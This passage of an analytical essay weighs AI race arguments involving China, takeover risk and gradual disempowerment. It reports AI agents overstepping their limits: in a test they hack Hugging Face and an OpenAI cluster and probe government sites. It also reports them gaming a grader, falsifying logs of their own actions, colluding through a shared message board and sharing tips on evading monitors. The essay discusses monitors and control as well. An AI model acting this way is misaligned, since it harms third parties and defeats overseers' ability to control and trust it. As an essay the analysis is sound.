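He judges the threat by access to AI, existing political power and a record of repression, and China ranks highest on the three combined. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around those safeguards. Most other autocracies cannot build frontier AI, although they could seize data centers that foreign companies have built there. AI companies have the models and the expertise but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

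Amodei runs one of the AI companies he ranks last, which he admits is awkward. His own government comes second in his ranking of dangers. He wants democracies to use AI for defense "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he worries about drone armies that a handful of people could command. On these points he agrees with people whose main fear is control by a few.

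He also answers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror. Powerful AI might find nuclear-armed submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect a launch, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce an obvious moment to retaliate. He thinks a balance of power would not solve the problem either. The world could divide into blocs that cannot defeat one another, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each government represses a population that has no powerful AI of its own. Because his case includes this possibility, it does not depend on anyone conquering the world, which makes it stronger than Aschenbrenner's.

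His most urgent recommendation is to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them. China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and he thinks the most important period of AI development will probably fall within those years.

### How the Chinese state uses AI

The best evidence of AI-assisted repression comes from Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, phones and official records and flagged people for investigation. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training," which meant detention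 camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

Human Rights Watch examined the Xinjiang police app in 2019 and found that it treated unusual electricity use, or a habit of avoiding the front door, as suspicious. Much of the software applied simple rules to large databases, and the police still did a lot of work by hand. A system with more capable AI would need fewer police and could interpret what people say. But the Xinjiang system shows that repression does not require the best AI.

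Censorship extends to the models themselves. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values." Under a technical standard from February 2024, they should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and test their models on banks of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought not to answer but no more than 5% of the harmless ones, so developers cannot pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

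The most striking case abroad is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes made up passwords. Anthropic is not a neutral source on China. The episode is also awkward for the argument made by Anthropic's chief executive, because the hackers used an American model and America's lead did not protect the victims.

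### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials say the United States is the country seeking dominance. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accuses Washington of using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold other countries back, and of spying on the whole world. That October, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The United States had sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

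Chinese leaders want an advantage too. According to Wong (2025), in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, Xi called on the country in April 2025 to become self-reliant and "secure a competitive edge in AI," though he did not name the United States.

To a Chinese official, Amodei's proposals would look like a plan to change China's government, though he presents them as defense. He wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "predominance" in AI, and he wants their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. In an earlier essay, he proposed offering authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they became democracies. Those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

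Even American warnings about safety can look like a bid for control. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary in an unofficial newsletter about Chinese technology, notes that Amodei's proposed slowdown could preserve both AI companies' commercial advantages and America's lead. The proposal would also have the companies help design the system meant to restrain them. This is partly a complaint about corporate power that plenty of Americans would share.

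The official complaints describe a real imbalance, though they are self-serving and come from a government that decides which questions its own citizens' chatbots may answer. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and American officials openly say they want dominance.

### Authoritarian and aggressive are different things

A government can oppress its own people without threatening its neighbors. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The United States has fought several since then, including one that Aschenbrenner uses to illustrate what a technological lead can do. A country's form of government doesn't settle how likely it is to use force abroad. Arming against China may also make China more dangerous, because weapons bought for defense look threatening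 to the other side. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

The best reply is that China may have shown restraint in the past because of the harm a war would have done to it. The Party claims Taiwan and has never renounced the use of force to take it. If AI let China invade with little harm to itself, its past restraint would be a poor guide to its future conduct. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Party's intentions, and his argument does not depend on knowing them. However, a Chinese strategist could make the same argument about the United States, whose conduct has also depended on its rivals' ability to hit back.

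Another reply is that repression inside China matters even if China never invades anyone, since 1.4 billion people live there. That is true, but it is less clear that an American lead would help them, and it would do more to protect Taiwan. The surveillance system in Xinjiang was running in 2017 on technology far behind today's, so the Party would have all the surveillance it needed even if it were three years behind the frontier.

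### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The prisoner's dilemma assumes a rival that is racing or about to start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, thinks this describes American companies much better than it describes China. One of his articles is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

Chinese policy documents give him considerable support. According to a Transformer article that draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, the AI+ Initiative is the most comprehensive statement of China's strategy, and it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to explore paths to general AI but commits to none of them. China's main planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine.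 The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would require.

Funding supports the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, one of China's better-known developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world. Trump, meanwhile, signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the official term "artificial intelligence," and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the "Era of Super Intelligence." If the two governments were judged by their vocabulary, only the American one would appear to be racing.

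Vocabulary alone is not a reliable guide to China's aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing makes policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its aims from published texts. China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and a government that cannot win a race in computing power has a strong reason to say it is pursuing a different goal. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI and reports that the authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI.

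The evidence is fairly strong that China had no crash program for superintelligence by mid-2026, but it is a much weaker guide to what China will do later. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would "wake up" only once AI had shown what it could do, so the lack of a program before then does not refute him. A national program may not even be necessary. American companies got this far without one, and a Chinese company close behind them could begin an intelligence explosion before the government had decided that it should.

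### Who promotes the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also ask who benefits from the story. In 2017, Transformer recounts, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, while it was questioning him about Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers, and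 by May 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* found the same argument being used against antitrust and privacy rules in 2023. Some critics go further and say the story could be self-fulfilling. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claims to describe. A small piece of evidence for this comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

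But the companies' motives don't determine whether the threat is real, and their interests differ. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips everywhere, while Anthropic says it wins by keeping them from China. Amodei puts the Communist Party at the top of his list and has still asked the whole industry to slow down. The critics have industry connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the debate, reports an older objection that talk of a cold war exaggerates China's abilities in AI, but this is harder to maintain now that Chinese models are a few months behind.

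The critics have a stronger argument when they object to what companies ask for in the name of the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the race matters, but estimates that concrete safety proposals would reduce America's progress by perhaps 1 or 2%. According to the same essay, the United States began with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be far too low for ordinary safety rules to give China the lead, so someone who fears the Communist Party can still want to regulate OpenAI.

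### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most thorough recent criticism in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They accept that superintelligence might bring enormous power but argue that racing for it is unwise, because a country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds.

Losing the race is the simplest of these dangers. At most one country can win, and a country that provokes a race may push a competitor to move faster than it otherwise would have.

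War could start in several ways. Governments under time pressure might hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is harder for inspectors to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they were stronger. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, presents this as a flaw in the case for racing, because a greater prize for the winner gives the losing side more reason to strike before the race is over.

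Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely this is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on data centers extremely risky. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway, makes much of the world's advanced chips.

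Loss of control changes the game most, because both countries would suffer from it. Suppose the expected harm from an escaped AI lowers each country's payoff by 2 points if one country races and by 3 if both do. A country that races alone now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both race, each gets −1, but a country that holds back while the other races gets −2. Racing is then the best choice only for a country that expects its rival to race. With these numbers, the outcome could depend on what each government believes about the other, and a false belief that China is racing could be enough to start the race.

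Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. He wants the United States to win first and then impose safety rules on everyone else. China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or let the United States disarm it with tolerable losses. The winner would also have to be willing to use the time its lead gave it to work on safety, and Trump's answer to Amodei in September suggests that his administration is not.

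Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the alternative looks no more realistic. If the United States held back and China's companies did not, the American lead would shrink, leaving less time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues concede that a treaty would be hard to verify, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so they put more hope in sharing alignment research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The United States could likewise share safety research while still withholding its chips.

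## The case that the danger is AI that escapes human control

Sharing safety research with a rival makes sense only if AI could harm both countries, whoever built it. Some researchers think AI far more capable than people will do that. They consider it a mistake to ask which person or country will win, because the winner would not control what it had built. Rendall and colleagues put this in terms of international relations, where no authority now stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could place itself above the rest, but if the AI escaped its makers, the AI would be above them all.

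The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whether its builder was American or Chinese, well-meaning or greedy.

### From high scores to the pursuit of power

Developers train a modern AI system's behavior instead of writing it line by line. They give the system tasks, score the results, and adjust billions of numbers inside it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. If a model earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites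 an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

A system trained this way may also end up with a goal that nobody chose. A goal here means a result that the system steers toward in many different situations, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and eating energy-rich food helped them do so. People evolved a taste for sweet things, and later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and do so in stranger ways once it had more options.

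The comparison with evolution has limits. Developers choose the training data, can partly inspect what a model has learned, and can retrain it when it misbehaves, whereas evolution provided no means of inspecting brains or explaining their purpose. Today's models are also very good at understanding what people mean. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it, as happened with OpenAI's agents in 2026.

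Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power, because money, computing time and freedom from interference are useful for most purposes. Most goals also require the system to stay switched on. Suppose an AI could bring about ten outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running. If it ranks the ten at random, there is a 90% chance that its favorite is one of those nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Training does not pick goals at random, though, and developers can reward a model for accepting shutdown. A system that only wants to finish a short task also has little use for large amounts of power. The argument is strongest for systems with long-term goals that their developers failed to shape.

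Developers could correct such a system if they noticed the problem, but noticing gets harder as AI improves. A person can check a short program but not a million lines of code, so the developer asks another AI to do it. A capable model may also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over. Developers must eventually rely on those results for a system that is strong enough, and if they are wrong, they get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch.

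Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion, but the four steps in their argument do not support that much confidence. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41%, which is still an extraordinary risk to take with everybody's life.

### Two stories and a warning

Windows on Theory summarizes a story from the book about an AI called Sable. Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and smuggles out copies of itself. It then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories. It uses these to make itself more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

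Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic, because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in believable companies and government offices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with several co-authors in April 2025. In the story, researchers find evidence that the fourth in a series of AI models is working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending they keep using it, and its successor eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they stop, rebuild the model so they can monitor it, and keep control. That outcome leaves a handful of people with enormous power over the world.

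The second ending qualifies the claim that it does not matter who wins. If a careful developer had a 10% chance of losing control and a hurried one had a 50% chance, everyone would have a strong interest in the careful one winning. But a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its caution, since a developer that is afraid of losing to China is likely to hurry.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how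 to keep it under control.

Christiano helped develop the kind of training he is criticizing, so his account of how it fails deserves weight. The three-year figure is harder to assess because it also depends on how quickly models improve and how well companies respond. Four months earlier, one of those companies had seen its models game a test on a very large scale.

### The attack on Hugging Face

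In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Afterward, METR sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

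Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the intended flaw is useless in 30 to 40% of them, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave one another messages in a software store that all the sandboxes shared. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

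By then the agents had a way to work out the hidden text for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped to learn on Hugging Face's servers how this grader worked. METR analyzed a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores, and they could have just submitted their answers.

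Over three days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took passwords and keys for internal systems, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring detected them that day. On July 20 the company linked them to the attack that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

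OpenAI could have prevented much of this with tools it already had. In late May, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand how much it mattered. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT in some cases reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

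The agents' reasoning is more troubling than the lapses in security. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. One agent that was already helping with the hacking vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, saying this would be social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

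### The government websites

OpenAI then reviewed what its agents had done on the internet during earlier training and testing, and found more cases. The one in Australia caused the most alarm. On June 18, an agent researching the cost of public healthcare reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government describes as non-public. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes and confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorized ways. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the number of systems accessed at four. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and emailed the government on September 10, 84 days after the agent reached the portal.

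OpenAI has confirmed that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this, and investigators were still examining it in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

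People dispute whether to call this a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site directed visitors to an entry point that required no password, so the agent may only have followed the site's directions. Four days later the Guardian reported on OpenAI's email to the government. As Bot Mutiny relays it, the company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface. That goes beyond opening a page that needs no password, even if the site was badly configured.

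In the United States, OpenAI confirmed only that its models had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and from the Census Bureau. The company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Its review was still going on, so the list may grow.

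The research lab Transluce found other activity in public web archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on June 17, including one crude, failed hacking attempt. The requests match a web-search test question about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to victims of race-related harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai," which points to OpenAI.

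Transluce also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attacks that apparently failed. The agents behind these requests seem to have been looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and Transluce does not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, the Justice Department and several states. Transluce found no case in any of this data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

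### How far the incidents support the argument

The incidents are strong evidence for the early steps. Training had rewarded cheating, and OpenAI found that agents tried to get around the limits of their environments more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some agents also gathered power on a small scale. They stopped working on their tasks and collected passwords and access because these might help the group. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn about the grader. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that taught models to work in teams.

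They are much weaker evidence of a long-term hostile goal. The agents were trying to pass a test or answer an obscure question, and METR describes no plan that went beyond the tests. But METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, or whether the same agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small trials meant to fool a grader that did not exist. METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though it could have missed others. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them far too long for a person to read, and it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that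 model's analysis, but it did notice that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

A case on a German wiki is more worrying, if the reports are right. Fortune (2026) described research that found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which used the site to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Those agents were working around people trying to stop them, which is closer to what people usually mean by loss of control than a plan to fool a grader is.

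### Bounded misalignment

Barak had published his reply to the takeover argument before OpenAI disclosed any of this. In Windows on Theory he grants that current models lie, cheat and disobey, but he thinks their misalignment is "bounded," meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow an instruction literally and miss the point, or try so hard to succeed that it breaks rules any sensible person would keep. He sees no sign of models pretending to work on one thing while secretly pursuing something unrelated, and he doesn't think this is because they are too weak to scheme. An OpenAI model had recently disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan.

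If Barak is right, developers can use AI to supervise AI. A model would not conspire with a monitor that has different instructions, because the two would share no secret goal. Adding more monitors would then catch more failures, and a monitor could be stronger than the model it watches. If all the models shared a secret goal, extra monitors would be useless.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first half of this well, because the agents were far too eager to succeed at the task they had been given. It fits the second half less well. Agents with different tasks cooperated within hours of finding one another, and some dropped their qualms when another agent told them to go ahead. Barak could answer that they were all taking the same test with the same goal, and that nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others. That is fair, but it means the incident did not test whether a monitor would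 resist persuasion by the agents it was watching.

Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink once models do much of the work of building their successors, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. If each generation has 90% as much misalignment as the one before, about 35% of the original amount remains after ten generations. At 110%, it grows to about 2.6 times the original. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with effort and investment, without any new discovery, but he admits this remains to be seen.

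METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible." METR's best guess was that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report it reviewed "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

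Barak and METR could both be right about the models of mid-2026, since a model can have both bounded faults and limited abilities. They differ on what to expect from stronger models. If models are safe because their faults are bounded, they could stay safe as they become more capable, but if they are safe because they are weak, that reason for thinking them safe will stop applying as they improve. Anthropic has released a stronger model since July.

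### What would change each side's mind

Barak's view would be much harder to defend if a monitor knowingly covered for the model it was checking, if a model secretly weakened the training of its successor, or if agents kept stolen access after a test ended and used it for something unrelated. One well-documented case of this kind would be strong evidence against his view.

The takeover argument would be weaker if models cheated less as they became more capable, including in tests they could not distinguish from real use. It would be weaker still if auditors could reliably find hidden goals that colleagues had planted in models, and then found none in the models companies sell. Good behavior alone is weaker evidence, because a capable enough schemer would behave well too. This makes the argument hard to refute, and its supporters should not treat good behavior as a sign of deception.

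Barak suggests getting around this difficulty by monitoring models throughout their training. A model just beginning to scheme would probably be bad at it, so its early attempts should be easy to catch. If companies watched closely at that stage and found no such attempts in generation after generation of models, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain where skilled schemers would come from.

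## The case that competition leaves nobody in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if auditors learn to find hidden goals and every AI does what its owner asks. They argue that this could happen without a plot by anyone or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the researchers think it may matter more that the systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. Because every modern society has had this dependence, it is easy to overlook how large its effect is.

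### Institutions that stop needing people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and on one long-running measure, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most production is therefore done by people and for people. Suppose the manager of a freight company wants to keep her human dispatchers. AI dispatchers work all night, need only computing power to copy, and require no payroll tax. If a competitor uses them and lowers its prices, she can do the same or lose her customers, and if she hesitates, her shareholders can replace her. Young people who see this coming stop training as dispatchers, so even a company that wanted to hire humans would find fewer good ones.

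In the milder version of this scenario, people stay comfortable on dividends or state payments while AI-run companies supplying one another make up a growing part of the economy. In the severe version, those companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food might become hard to afford even if entertainment is almost free.

Governments would lose some of their reasons to serve citizens once they no longer needed them as taxpayers or soldiers, as Drago and Laine also argue. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials under pressure from faster rivals abroad would let AI draft legislation, and the rules would multiply until no legislator could follow them. Elections would continue and ministers would still sign the bills, but a minister who wanted to change a rule would have to ask an AI what the rule does.

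The argument about culture is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, habits and art as things that compete to be copied. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful an idea could get. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep such an idea circulating without healthy human believers. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

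Relying on a well-functioning government to fix a failing economy has its own risks. If voters make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on them. This is a weak point in Barak's argument that voters would never put up with a permanent underclass. A government with the power to protect people from AI propaganda would also have more power over what they hear. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades.

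The proposed remedies are modest. They include measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, taxing AI revenue, requiring humans to make critical decisions, and giving citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. Any country that limits AI gives up some growth, so the limits would probably not last unless its competitors adopted them too. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

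### Whether the owners would still be in charge

Somebody would own these machines, though. Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's study of coups, accepts in his self-described rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that wages could disappear. But the income would then go to human owners of capital, and AI could invest it for them. People with money would also still choose which films and ideas to pay for. Most of the population might lose its influence this way, but the result would be control by a few.

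Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could lose power too. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might make better ones. And because the process is gradual, he thinks people could respond to problems as they appear.

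I would not rely much on the last point. Barak observes in Windows on Theory that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and a slow loss of influence looks much more like climate change.

In an interview that Wilbin summarizes, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answers the point about owners with examples from history. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Property and a title may therefore not be enough to keep anyone in control.

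The comparison is only partly convincing. England's kings did not lose power quietly. It took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. More importantly, the power they lost went to other people. To support Kulveit's conclusion, Duvenaud needs to explain why no human would end up with the power.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between people and an AI that does not care about them. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. It would give people at most 1 − θ of all resources in return for that help. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. When θ is 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20%, so a deal that suits both sides is possible, although the AI may give less if it bargains hard. When θ reaches 0.95, it would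 give up at most 5%, and people end up worse off however large the economy is. They can improve their position only if they can make a failure to agree worse for the AI than just losing their help.

If AI has no goals of its own, Mohseni says, the bargain is with whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everybody else. This agrees with Davidson, but Mohseni also shows that selfish systems can spread when systems that keep more resources grow faster. Suppose a generous system leaves 20% of its resources to the public and a selfish one leaves nothing. If inspectors catch the selfish system half the time and confiscate 30% of what it has, it loses 15% on average, which is less than the 20% the generous system gives up, so it still grows faster.

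Mohseni derives this rule for AI systems with different values, but the arithmetic is the same for companies whose AI is perfectly obedient. A generous owner would stay in charge of a shrinking share of the economy. A regulator could reverse the result by raising the expected penalty above 20%, if it could still enforce one.

Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the scenario himself, with about 20 frontier companies and several competing blocs of countries. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who object to this use AI less, start fewer companies and own less each year. He found this more convincing than he expected. However, the AI in his version spends some time on worthless projects of its own, which makes it mildly misaligned. The scenario therefore doesn't show that things go wrong when every AI obeys.

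Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe with hardly any serious opposition. But people organize, and they may do so before the technology arrives because they expect it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity." This is a good objection for the next few years, and the success of groups favoring safety rules in the November midterms fits it. It weakens later, because a strike does little harm to a company that no longer needs the strikers. Opposition can also make events more dangerous instead of slowing them down.

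### A race between two developers

Davidson expects the few people at the top to cooperate, and a simple game shows when they would. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to slow down, which means testing their models properly and keeping people involved in decisions. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

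Competition between two AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two countries. Each developer gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

Now suppose that any race lowers each developer's payoff by 2, whoever starts it. An accident might ruin the whole industry, for example, or the executives might have to live in the society the race produces.

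| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

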